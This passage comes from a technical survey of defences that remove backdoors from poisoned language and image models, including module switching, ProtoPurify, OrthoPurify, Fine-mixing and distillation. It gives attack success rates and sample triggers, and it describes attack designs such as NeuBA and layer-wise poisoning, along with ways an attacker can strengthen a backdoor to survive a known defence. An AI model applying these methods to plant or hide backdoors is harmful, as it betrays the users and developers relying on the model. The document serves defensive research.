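2. Search for a high-scoring pattern. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random patterns, makes small changes to good ones, and discards the lowest scorers.
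3. Build the candidate models. With two source models, one pattern gives two candidates, because either model can fill either role.
4. Choose a candidate with the help of 20 to 50 clean examples per label.

The first two steps use only the architecture, so they don't require running a model or looking at its weights. A search took 2.6 hours on a desktop processor for two models and 4.3 hours for four. Building a merged model then took 16 seconds. Li, Arora and colleagues reused the RoBERTa-large pattern on two other classifiers of the same shape, BERT-large and DeBERTa-large, and it worked better than averaging on both.

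In step 4, the defender looks for the label that an attacker might have targeted. For each label, the defender adjusts a random input until the model predicts that label, then records the model's last-layer features. The defender suspects the label whose features lie farthest from those of clean examples, and keeps the candidate whose features on clean text least resemble the features recorded for the suspected label. This step resembles a search for the trigger, but the defender doesn't have to recover one. It requires a short list of possible labels, which a chat model doesn't have.

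The table compares module switching with plain averaging for pairs of RoBERTa-large models trained on SST-2 film reviews. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Models combined | Backdoor tested | Averaging | Switching | Benign floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word and word substitution | Word substitution | 50.3 | 39.0 | 12.8 |
| Rare word and word substitution | Rare word | 74.0 | 41.7 | 4.1 |
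| Rare word and inserted sentence | Rare word | 56.3 | 36.9 | 4.1 |
| Rare word and inserted sentence | Inserted sentence | 7.4 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Rare word and syntactic | Rare word | 63.9 | 40.5 | 4.1 |
| Rare word and syntactic | Syntactic | 29.0 | 27.7 | 16.5 |
| Rare word and clean | Rare word | 39.3 | 12.2 | 4.1 |

Switching caused almost no loss of ability. Clean accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.2%, compared with 96.1% to 96.3% for averaging and 95.9% for a never-poisoned model.

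The word-substitution backdoor had an ASR of 98.0% before any defence. Switching removed about 69% of the backdoor's increase in ASR above the floor, and averaging removed about 56%. Switching helped most against the rare-word trigger, but that trigger still worked on 37% to 42% of reviews whenever both models contained backdoors. With a clean partner, its ASR fell to within about eight percentage points of the floor. Using three backdoored models worked better than using two, with an average ASR below 20%.

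When Li, Arora and colleagues stopped the search early, the pattern scored lower on the rules and was less effective against backdoors. But no particular set of modules seems to be essential, since three searches with different random starts agreed on only 10 of the 144 positions. The defender can therefore use a different pattern if an attacker knows the first one and puts the backdoor in the modules it will keep. Switching modules also beat averaging the models when several of them shared a backdoor.

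The advantage was less consistent on image classifiers. Switching cut the average ASR from 39.6% to 18.5% for one pair of backdoored Vision Transformers, but the two methods were within one percentage point of each other for another pair.

### Substituting modules one at a time

Module switching applies the same pattern to every suspect model, whereas *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses which modules to replace based on the suspect model's behaviour. Its method, guided module substitution, takes replacements from a single proxy model of the same architecture. It selects them greedily, picking the best available replacement at each step without reconsidering earlier ones. The score for a replacement balances how well the model still performs its task against how strongly the backdoor still acts.

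The method was especially effective against word substitution. An earlier version of the study, *Cut the Deadwood Out* (2024), reports an ASR of 9.7% for that attack on SST-2, compared with 58.8% for the best rival defence. Module switching left an ASR of 39.0%, but in a different experiment with two backdoored models. Tong and colleagues also report success on larger language models that generate text, and say the proxy doesn't have to be trustworthy.

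The improvement depends on extra information. Clean examples alone show how well a model performs its task, but a signal about the backdoor has to come from data that the backdoor affects in some way. The study addresses backdoors discovered after a model is in use, when a defender may have suspicious examples. Tong and colleagues say that their method tolerates inaccurate knowledge of the data, so it requires less than knowing the trigger but still requires some information. A defender who has only downloaded a model and suspects nothing specific may be unable to provide that information.

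### Treating a backdoor as a vector

A defender can also try to subtract the backdoor. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define a backdoor vector as

v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

where the two sets of weights come from fine-tuning the same starting model on the same task, with and without poisoned examples. Adding v to the clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from the backdoored model removes it. In practice, a defender with the exact clean counterpart would have no need to subtract anything, so the method is useful only if a vector from one backdoor also weakens others.

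Pawlak and colleagues therefore train their own backdoored model with a simple trigger, a white square, and subtract its vector from the model they want to protect. They report that this works against unknown attacks. All their tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the triggers were patches on images. *From Parameters to Feature Space*, also on CLIP-style models, argues that direct subtraction forces a poor trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving performance on clean tasks, because the weights involved in each are hard to separate.

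### Prototypes from simulated attacks

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, apply the idea to language models with a method called ProtoPurify. They remove only part of the suspect model's changes, and use a collection of simulated backdoors to decide which part:

1. Fine-tune pairs of models from the same base, one on poisoned data and one on clean data, for several attacks and datasets. Subtract each clean model from its backdoored counterpart to get a pool of backdoor vectors.
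2. Average the vectors for each dataset into a "prototype", and pick the prototype most similar to the suspect model's task vector.
3. Compare the two layer by layer, and leave the early layers alone up to the point where the similarity rises sharply.
4. In each later layer, split the suspect model's weight changes into independent components, and shrink the components that align most closely with the prototype by 90% to 100%.

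The method needs the clean model in each pair. When Chen, Sun and colleagues used the backdoored models' task vectors without subtracting the clean ones, the prototypes contained ordinary learning as well as the backdoor. The ASR stayed between 46% and 74% on SST-2, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 24% on an emotion-recognition task.

The next table shows results for the full method on Llama3-8B with SST-2. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both in per cent. CBA is the attack with several trigger words, VPI is an attack triggered by a topic, and *Lethe* is the same team's earlier merging defence.

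| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | *Lethe* | ProtoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 95.7 / 100.0 | 58.1 / 9.9 | 93.5 / 57.8 | 91.3 / 4.4 |
| BadEdit | 95.1 / 93.2 | 73.3 / 11.8 | 79.8 / 19.1 | 92.5 / 9.3 |
| VPI | 96.4 / 100.0 | 76.5 / 24.0 | 92.6 / 17.6 | 93.8 / 16.3 |
| Rare word | 95.4 / 100.0 | 77.4 / 24.7 | 93.5 / 19.1 | 92.5 / 9.3 |

Across five classification datasets and these four attacks, the ASR after ProtoPurify averaged about 10% on Llama3-8B and 14% on Mistral-7B. The worst case was 33%, for VPI on Mistral-7B. Chen, Sun and colleagues don't report the ASR for models without a backdoor, so some of the remaining ASR may be ordinary error.

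The comparison with other defences is less certain. In the team's earlier tests, clean fine-tuning preserved accuracy but did not weaken the CBA backdoor. This is the reverse of the result here, so the fine-tuning set-up probably differed. The accuracy for VPI on the emotion task after ProtoPurify is also in doubt, because it is 86.1% in the main results but 46.1% in the ablation results for what appears to be the same test.

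ProtoPurify also worked on chat models, using prototypes built only from classification tasks. On Llama3-8B, it cut the attack success rate from 59.5% to 8.5% for the multi-turn DTBA attack and from 99.0% to 8.0% for VPI. The performance score on clean prompts fell by 0.5 and 3 points, respectively.

Building the pool takes substantial resources, but a defender can reuse it for any suspect model with the same base, and cleaning each model takes 5 to 10 minutes. Running ProtoPurify on never-poisoned models lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on the emotion task and 2.6 on SST-2. An attacker who knows the method can strengthen the backdoor in advance, but strengthening it by 50% cut the model's clean accuracy to 48.3%. Strengthening it by 20% kept the model usable, and ProtoPurify still reduced the average ASR to 8.6% and 11.1% on the two tasks.

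### Projecting out suspicious directions

OrthoPurify, from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, doesn't need example backdoors. The defender works out what ordinary fine-tuning would have changed and treats large departures from those changes as suspicious. The tests used vision-language models, with triggers in the images.

The defender starts from the public pre-trained weights and fine-tunes them for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This is far too little to train a good model, but enough to show the main directions in which clean training moves the weights. The defender then extracts the ten strongest directions from this short update and from the suspect model's update, and measures the angles between the two sets. In one set of comparisons, most directions lay within 30° of a clean counterpart, while one was always more than 70° away.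 The method removes every direction beyond 50°:

W′ = W_suspect − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

ΔW is the suspect weights minus the pre-trained ones, and the columns of D are the suspicious directions. Suppose fine-tuning changed the weights of a matrix with two inputs and one output by (3, 4), and only the second input direction is suspicious. The formula subtracts (0, 4) and keeps the change of 3. The matrix then responds to inputs along the suspicious direction exactly as it did before fine-tuning, so a backdoor already in the pre-trained weights would survive.

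OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. In the image-captioning tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean fine-tuning left five of the six attacks with success rates above 83%. OrthoPurify may have succeeded partly because the attacker's goal was a fixed phrase ("you have been hacked lol"), which a small disruption could break. But clean fine-tuning and pruning often failed against attacks with the same goal.

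The method still worked when attackers had fine-tuned all seven billion of the model's weights. Accuracy usually changed little, although it fell by nearly nine points in one of the question-answering tests. The risk of damage is greater for a model with specialised skills, because the 64 clean examples may not reveal a direction that those skills depend on. The method would then remove a legitimate skill as though it were a backdoor.

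### When no clean model exists

ProtoPurify and OrthoPurify both require clean starting weights. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) assumes that the defender has only the suspect model and some clean text.

To locate the backdoor in a poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, researchers first undid parts of the changes made by poisoning. Undoing all the changes to attention left the backdoor working, while undoing all the changes to the feed-forward modules removed it. But undoing the feed-forward changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers of the 32 was not enough, wherever those layers were. Shuffling the changes between layers didn't stop the backdoor either.

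These results challenge module switching's assumptions that a backdoor sits in specific modules and that its path is fragile. If a few altered feed-forward modules anywhere in a chat model can set off the backdoor, a switching pattern that keeps about half of the suspect model's modules may leave many of the altered ones in place. Li, Arora and colleagues demonstrated their method on classifiers, where backdoors may be easier to break.

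Li and Kim look for the parts of the model that new backdoors tend to use. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Both copies in a pair train on the same clean data, and the second also learns an invented backdoor, such as responding to "PurpleWolf" with "You are garbage!". Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's gives Δ_i. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is present in both copies, so it largely cancels out.

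The method then scores each feed-forward channel j (a neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights):

s_j = average of ‖Δ_ij‖ + 0.01 · average of max(0, cos(Δ_ij, Δ_kj))

The first average is taken over the six pairs and measures how much the invented backdoors changed the channel. The second is taken over every combination of two pairs, i and k, and measures whether the backdoors changed the channel in the same direction. The defender gives fresh random weights to the highest-scoring 3% of channels in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Five passes of fine-tuning over about 200 clean examples then repair the damage.

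The table shows the ASR in per cent, averaged over five attacks, when the defender can change all the weights. In the sentiment tests, the attacker wants the model to respond with an insult.

| Model | Attacker's goal | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sentiment | 28.2 | 30.0 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Sentiment | 52.4 | 52.2 | 17.9 | 3.2 |
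| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 45.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Refusal | 84.8 | 87.8 | 61.8 | 26.5 |

The refusal results on the 7B model are the clearest success, because the baseline rate of needless refusals is close to zero. On the 13B model, the same kind of backdoor still worked on about a quarter of triggered prompts. Some sentiment backdoors barely worked to begin with, which lowers the starting averages.

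The method slightly reduced ability. For the 7B model with a sentiment backdoor, the average score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks was 63.5 after the method, compared with 65.0 after clean fine-tuning and 66.3 for the never-poisoned model. The larger drawback is the computation required. The six pairs take 12 training runs before the final repair, and the defender has to repeat them for each new suspect model because the copies start from that model.

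Li and Kim compare their method to a vaccine, reasoning that exposure to several different backdoors should reveal what they have in common. One ablation only partly supports this idea. Ranking channels only by the size of the changes left an ASR of 10.3% in a refusal test, about the same as the 10.7% from the full score. Ranking them only by agreement in direction left 77.0%. But using six pairs instead of one reduced the ASR from 40.9% to 10.7%.

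*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found much weaker results in a separate test of the method on two 4-billion-parameter models whose backdoors worked about 99% of the time. The method reduced the average ASR over six attacks to 37.6% on Gemma-3-4B and 27.8% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 69.3% and 65.4% after clean fine-tuning. It did worst where the backdoor inserted a secret key into generated code. On Qwen3-4B, at least 74% of those attacks still worked with a rare-word trigger. Benchmark scores didn't fall.

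### How closely the examples must match

None of these methods needs to know the actual trigger, but several learn from other backdoors.

| Method | Clean data | Other weights | Example backdoors | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module switching | 20–50 examples per label | At least one model for a related task, clean or not | None | Text and image classifiers |
| Guided module substitution | Some, possibly inaccurate | One proxy model, trusted or not | A backdoor signal from data | Language models |
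| Subtracting a backdoor vector | Any image dataset | Pre-trained weights | One, with a simple trigger | Image models |
| ProtoPurify | Public datasets | Clean base model | A pool of simulated attacks | Language models |
| OrthoPurify | 64 examples | Pre-trained weights | None | Vision-language models |
| Li and Kim | About 200 examples, plus data for the pairs | None | Six invented backdoors | Language models |

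OrthoPurify is fully trigger-agnostic. Module switching is nearly trigger-agnostic, but it does search for a suspect label. The methods that use example backdoors are trigger-agnostic only to the extent that their examples share something with the attacker's backdoor.

Pawlak and colleagues added one backdoor vector to image models and measured whether it strengthened a different backdoor. The effect was strong when the two triggers were patches in different positions, but weaker when the backdoors had different target labels or came from different tasks. Subtracting a backdoor vector probably has the same limits.

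On language models, ProtoPurify provides the best evidence that examples can work without a close match. DTBA was not one of the attacks in the classification tests, yet prototypes from classification tasks largely removed it from a chat model. A closer match still helped, as the ASR was lower and accuracy higher when Chen, Sun and colleagues chose simulated attacks of the same type as the real one than when they selected them at random. In the main classification tests, they excluded prototypes made from the dataset under test, but they describe no similar exclusion for the attack type, so the pool may have contained prototypes of backdoors very similar to the one being removed.

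Li and Kim's invented backdoors can resemble the real one even more closely. In their illustrated example, the real backdoor responds to "BadMagic" with "You are stupid!", and the invented ones respond to phrases such as "RedGhost" and "ColdDragon" with similar insults. A defender who didn't know the attacker's goal would have no reason to choose insults. A harder test would be to use only invented backdoors that respond to rare words with insults, and then try to remove a real one that inserts faulty code when a certain topic comes up.

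## Resetting weights and retraining

Li and Kim's method involves a long search for the channels a backdoor is likely to use, then gives a small set of them new random values. Other defences reset weights with much less searching, or none. In these, the defender overwrites part of the suspect model with random numbers or with values from a trusted copy, then retrains it on clean data to repair the damage.

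A defender's options range from changing nothing, which keeps the backdoor, to replacing every weight and training from scratch, which removes any backdoor but also everything useful in the suspect model. Liu and colleagues noted in 2018 that adding very large random noise amounts to starting from random weights, so enough noise must erase any backdoor. They did not establish how much is needed.

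The clean data has to restore whatever the reset destroyed, so the amount of clean data limits how much a defender can reset. A defender with 64 labelled film reviews can repair only light damage, and so must reset less than one with a full training set could. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a study of instruction-tuned models, warns that defences of this kind may remove critical weights and may require a clean external model.

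### Why resetting the top layers often fails

The simplest choice is to reset the layers nearest the output. Lower layers hold general features of language that take a lot of training to relearn, while upper layers adapt most to a particular task. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded BERT already does a little of this by putting a new, randomly initialised classifier on top.

Some attacks are designed to work even after the user adds a new classifier. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, built one called NeuBA, which poisons a model before the user fine-tunes it. They trained BERT to output a fixed list of numbers whenever the text contained a rare symbol such as "⊗". The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task, because the new classifier will assign that list to some label, and every text containing the symbol will then get that label.

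As a defence, the team reset BERT's last layer, its pooler (a small layer between the last layer and the classifier), or both, then fine-tuned the model on the user's full training set. Resetting only the pooler worked best. The table gives the ASR for each label as a percentage. The last column shows how often specially chosen words produced that label in a clean BERT, a rough guide to the benign floor.

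| Dataset and label | No defence | Pooler reset | Fine-pruning | Clean BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive | 100.0 | 58.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| SST-2, negative | 93.0 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| OLID, offensive | 99.9 | 26.6 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| OLID, not offensive | 91.9 | 75.9 | 44.6 | 30.4 |
| Enron email, spam | 99.2 | 26.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Enron email, not spam | 92.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The reset lowered performance on clean inputs by at most half a point, but on each dataset the backdoor kept working for at least one label. Fine-pruning did better here than in most other tests on transformers, but the team chose the share of neurons to prune partly by how well it stopped the attack, which a defender without the trigger cannot do.

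*UOR* (2023) tried the same three resets against a stronger attack of this type, and none of them worked. It suggests that the lower layers have already tied the trigger to a distinctive internal signal before the text reaches the reset layer. New weights at the top change the output this signal produces, and perhaps the label it leads to, but triggered texts remain distinct from the rest. This may be why the pooler reset protected one label in a dataset much better than the other. The NeuBA backdoor may also have been fragile. When *UOR* tested it as a baseline on SST-2, ordinary fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 11.9%, compared with 9.6% for a clean model.

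Image models show a similar pattern. On the convolutional network VGGNet, resetting the last layer left NeuBA's ASR at 98% or more, and resetting further layers reduced accuracy without stopping the attack. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) reset up to eight of the last convolutional layers in a network that recognises pet breeds. The ASR stayed high until the reset covered the last four layers, when it fell from 99.7% to 32.9%. Accuracy declined with each additional layer reset, so a defender who stopped at the first noticeable loss might not have reset enough layers to weaken the backdoor.

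An attacker can also deliberately put the backdoor in the first layers. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, observed that fine-tuning changes the top layers of BERT substantially but the first layers very little. Ordinary poisoning computes its error only at the final output, so most of the backdoor ends up in the top layers, where later fine-tuning can remove it. Their attack attaches a classifier to the output of every layer and trains all of them to respond to the trigger, so the first layers learn the backdoor too.

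They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean SST-2 reviews at a high learning rate. The ASR of the ordinary rare-word backdoor fell to 12.0%, close to the floor of 8.9%, but that of the layer-wise one stayed at 56.5%. In the fine-tuned model, the backdoor had faded only in the top few layers. They did not test resets, but the result suggests that resetting the top layers would remove the part where this backdoor was already weakest. Resetting the first layers as well would reach it, but would also erase much of what BERT learned in pre-training.

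### Resetting to the pre-trained values

A defender with a trusted copy of the pre-trained model can avoid most of that price by restoring weights to their earlier values. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, assume that an attacker took the official BERT, fine-tuned it on poisoned data and published the result. The official weights are then clean, and only the changes made in fine-tuning are suspect. The defender mixes the two models:

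W_mix = m ⊙ W_suspect + (1 − m) ⊙ W_pre

Here m is a random list of ones and zeros, with one entry per weight, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Each weight therefore comes whole from one model or the other. The share of ones, ρ, is the share of suspect weights that the defender keeps. The procedure is:

1. Set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy, such as 89% on SST-2.
2. Mix the models with a small ρ, fine-tune the result on a few clean examples and measure its accuracy.
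3. Raise ρ until accuracy passes the threshold.

This stopping rule doesn't need the trigger, and it keeps as little of the suspect model as the accuracy target allows. For one rare-word backdoor on SST-2, keeping between 5% and 30% of the suspect weights worked, and about 20% was best. Keeping a random 20% reduces the changes from the suspect model's original fine-tuning to a fifth of their size on average, as averaging the suspect model with four copies of the pre-trained one would. This weakens the model's skill at the task along with the backdoor, and mixing the weights without fine-tuning afterwards greatly reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean examples then restores the skill, but nothing in those examples would restore the backdoor.

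Word embeddings need separate treatment. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the model, and some attacks work mainly by altering the embedding of the trigger word. Fine-tuning on clean text updates only the embeddings of words that appear in it, so a rare trigger word keeps its altered one. Restoring all the embeddings would discard useful learning about other rare words. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues instead score each word i by

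‖δ_i‖₂ / log(max(f_i, 20))

where δ_i is how far its embedding has moved from the pre-trained value and f_i is how often the word occurs in normal text. Embeddings of common words move further in fine-tuning, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency. A trigger word is rare in normal text but common in the poisoned data, so its embedding moves much further than its frequency predicts. In one SST-2 model the trigger word scored 0.44, while every other word scored below 0.1.

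The defender restores the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words. This is close to searching for the trigger, but the defender doesn't have to identify which of the 200 words it is. Against an attack that altered only the trigger's embedding, this step reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 44.6% to 14.3%. Without it, mixing left ASRs between 10% and 45% across seven rare-word and inserted-sentence attacks on SST-2, so mixing alone also removes much of the backdoor.

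### What 64 examples can repair

The main tests applied the full method to the same seven attacks on three sets of reviews, using 64 clean examples for repair. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy before → after | Accuracy of official BERT trained on the 64 examples | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after Fine-mixing, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.7 → 89.5 | 76.1 | 100.0 | 16.6 (13.1–22.8) |
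| IMDB | 93.3 → 91.6 | 69.5 | 100.0 | 17.9 (7.1–66.2) |
| Amazon | 95.5 → 93.6 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 12.0 (5.9–21.1) |

A defender could avoid the suspect model by training the official BERT on the 64 examples, but accuracy would then be 11 to 22 points lower than with Fine-mixing. Using the suspect model leaves some risk. On IMDB, one rare-word backdoor still had an ASR of 66.2% after Fine-mixing. The attacker had planted it from the start of fine-tuning, and such backdoors were generally harder to remove than those added to a model that had already learned the task.

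Fine-mixing also did well against two attacks that defeated or resisted other methods. On SST-2, it cut the ASR of the syntactic trigger to 22.1%, near the floors that Arora and colleagues (16.8%) and Zhao and colleagues (25.5%) measured for such triggers. It cut the ASR of layer-wise poisoning to 15.8%, whereas PURE, the head-pruning method, left 71% in Zhao and colleagues' test on the same dataset. The set-ups differed, but a plausible reason for the gap is that random selection resets weights in every layer, including the low ones that this attack poisons.

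Selecting the weights by how much fine-tuning had changed them worked worse than choosing at random. When the defender kept the most-changed weights and restored the rest, the average ASR on SST-2 was 25.4%, compared with 16.6% for random selection. The selective variant worked only when the defender kept between 1% and 5% of the suspect weights, a range that was easy to miss. It was also easier to evade. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues trained a backdoor while penalising the size of the trigger word's embedding, to hide it from the embedding score. That attack kept an ASR of 59.5% against the selective variant and 21.9% against random mixing. The later *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) also selects weights, estimating how likely each one is to be poisoned instead of giving them all the same chance of a reset.

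On harder tasks, the repair data limits how well the reset works. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and QNLI is the question-and-answer task from the merging tests. The team accepted any accuracy above 80% on these tasks, although the backdoored models started at about 90%. The table shows the ASR after Fine-mixing for the backdoor that was hardest to remove, which was triggered by an inserted sentence and planted from the start of fine-tuning.

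| Clean examples | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 88.7% | 86.0% |
| 128 | 46.3% | 77.2% |
| 256 | 41.1% | 60.7% |
| 512 | 37.8% | 21.9% |

After training on 64 examples, the official BERT scores 50% on QNLI, no better than guessing. The defender therefore has to rely on the suspect model's weights for most of the ability to do the task, and those weights also carry much of the backdoor. With more examples, the model can reach 80% using fewer suspect weights. Even with 512, the defender loses about ten points of accuracy, and the QQP backdoor still works on more than a third of triggered inputs.

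Like OrthoPurify, Fine-mixing cannot remove a backdoor that is already in the pre-trained weights, such as NeuBA's.

### Random resets repaired by the suspect model

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, repair a suspect model without labels or a trusted pre-trained model. They copy the model, set some of the copy's weights to random values, and train the copy to reproduce the original's output probabilities on clean images. The original can serve as the teacher because its outputs on images without the trigger are mostly the same as a clean model's. The same reasoning applies to distillation in general.

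The share of weights reset varies by layer. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, it is 1% in the earliest layers, rising in steps to 27% in the last two blocks, and 10% in the final classifier. Because the later layers are much larger, this comes to about 20% of all weights. The table below shows results with 2,500 unlabelled images for repair, averaged over six attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both in per cent.

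| Dataset | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Reset and distil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 92.7 / 97.2 | 92.0 / 21.3 | 92.3 / 22.6 | 91.6 / 3.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.9 / 97.5 | 99.8 / 54.9 | 99.7 / 51.8 | 97.1 / 0.5 |

The method removed far more of the backdoors than fine-tuning or fine-pruning did, although both had labeled data. But it ended with slightly lower accuracy than they did, especially on traffic signs, where the labels let them improve on the original model.

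The layer-by-layer schedule contributed little. Resetting the same 20% evenly across the network gave practically the same result, with an accuracy of 91.4% and an ASR of 3.9%. Putting most of the reset in the early layers lowered the ASR to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 86.3%. Early layers detect simple features, such as edges, that all later layers depend on. Matching the original's outputs was not enough to restore these features.

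The choice of repair images mattered more. When the team repaired CIFAR-10 models with photographs of other objects, accuracy held at 91.1%, but the average ASR rose to 15.3%. One backdoor, whose trigger was faint random noise blended into the picture, still had an ASR of 61.8%. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of the new photographs contained similar noise, which would have led the copy to relearn part of the backdoor from its teacher. All of these tests used images.

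### Noise and repair in generative models

Research on unlearning has produced the closest test on models that write text. Unlearning tries to remove a known ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, in such a way that a little further training does not bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call their method UNDO. They first train the model to suppress the ability, then damage a copy of the suppressed model, and finally train the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. The damage follows the formula

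θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α moves the model along the range from no change to full reset. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model is completely random. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and the noise drawn for it is 0.20. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212.

Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off on models with 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. They raised α in steps from 0.1 to 0.8 and repaired each model until it had regained at least 95% of its teacher's performance in English or had gone through the pre-training data once. Larger values of α made Korean harder to relearn and the repair longer, roughly linearly. When the ability to remove was multiplication and division, the gains were meaningful only from α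 = 0.55. At the strongest setting, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but UNDO used 60–80% of the computation that training from scratch would have taken. The noise mattered little, and shrinking all the weights without adding noise often worked as well.

Another experiment in the study shows why the damage is necessary. The team trained the original bilingual model until its outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of a model that had never seen Korean. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than a randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs. This training had hidden the ability but not removed it from the weights, much as clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place.

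A larger model takes more compute to repair. With Gemma-2-2B and α = 0.25, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the average score on the MMLU exam fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, because they retrained it on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pre-training data.

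These results apply only partly to backdoors. UNDO's teacher no longer shows the unwanted ability because the developers knew what to suppress. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to skip that suppression step and rely on the repair text not containing the trigger, as Pang and colleagues do. Lee and colleagues also measured how fast an ability returns with training, whereas a surviving backdoor works as soon as the trigger appears, without further training. Removing a backdoor may therefore require more or less damage than preventing relearning does.

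Layer reinitialisation appears to be the least tested of these methods on large language models. Resetting only a few layers would probably fail, since Li and Kim had to undo the poisoning in the feed-forward modules of at least 12 of a chat model's 32 layers. A defender without the original weights would have to reset the modules in a similar number of layers to random values. Retraining more than a third of them would probably take far more text than the few hundred examples most of these defences assume.

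## Distilling a suspect model into a clean student

Distillation goes further than any reset, because the defender keeps none of the suspect model's weights. They take another model, which they believe is clean, and train it to imitate the suspect model's answers. The suspect model is the teacher and the clean model is the student. Once the student is good enough, the defender deletes the teacher. (Pang and colleagues' method differs in this respect, since its student was a partly reset copy of the suspect model.)

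A defender who distils a suspect model hopes that the student won't inherit its backdoor. Developers mostly distil models because a small student costs less to run than a large teacher, and much of the evidence comes from researchers who asked whether these developers would inherit a backdoor by accident.

### Text and probabilities

The simplest kind of distillation uses only text. The defender collects prompts, records the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them. This works even if the defender can't see inside the teacher.

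Another common kind uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position in an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the student learns to reproduce the whole list. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) · log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only three tokens, to which the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is then about 0.085, and training reduces it by moving the student's numbers towards the teacher's. This is easiest when both models have the same vocabulary, so students often come from the teacher's own family.

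Developers often soften the probabilities first, by dividing the model's raw scores z_v by a temperature T:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature gives the unlikely tokens more influence on the student.

### Why the backdoor should be lost

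The full training loss adds up the divergence over every position n of every answer:

L = Σ_{x in D} Σ_n KL( p_T(· | x, y_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<n) )

where D is the set of training prompts and y_<n is the answer up to position n. If no prompt or answer contains the trigger, no term in this sum depends on what the teacher does when the trigger is present. A clean teacher and a backdoored one that behave identically on D would give the same loss and the same gradients, and therefore the same student.

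The same gap in the data lets a backdoor survive clean fine-tuning. In a clean student, what survives is the student's own clean behaviour.

The argument assumes that a backdoored teacher behaves exactly like a clean one on ordinary prompts. Planting a backdoor may also shift those outputs slightly, and the shifts can carry information. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a small network to memorise random labels for a set of points, then trained students on 60% of the points. Because the labels were random, the labels of those points could not help predict the rest. Students trained on the labels alone scored about 30% on the remaining points, no better than guessing among three labels, while students trained to match the teacher's probabilities scored about 50%.

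At a temperature of 10, some students distilled from a small transformer that had memorised sums recovered every answer that the researchers had held back. At 0.1, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher. With enough probabilities to match, a student can copy the teacher's behaviour on inputs that the student never saw. Leaving the trigger out of the data therefore does not guarantee a clean student, although these were toy tasks, and a rare trigger may be much less like the training prompts than one memorised sum is like another.

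### Six backdoored Llama-2 models

De Muri and colleagues tested six backdoored Llama-2 models from earlier research, all of which answered harmful requests more often when their trigger was present. They distilled each into a clean Llama-2 Chat 7B by training it to match the backdoored model's probabilities on Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 general instructions. A language model then judged the answers to 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

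| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher ASR | Teacher false trigger rate | Student ASR | Student false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
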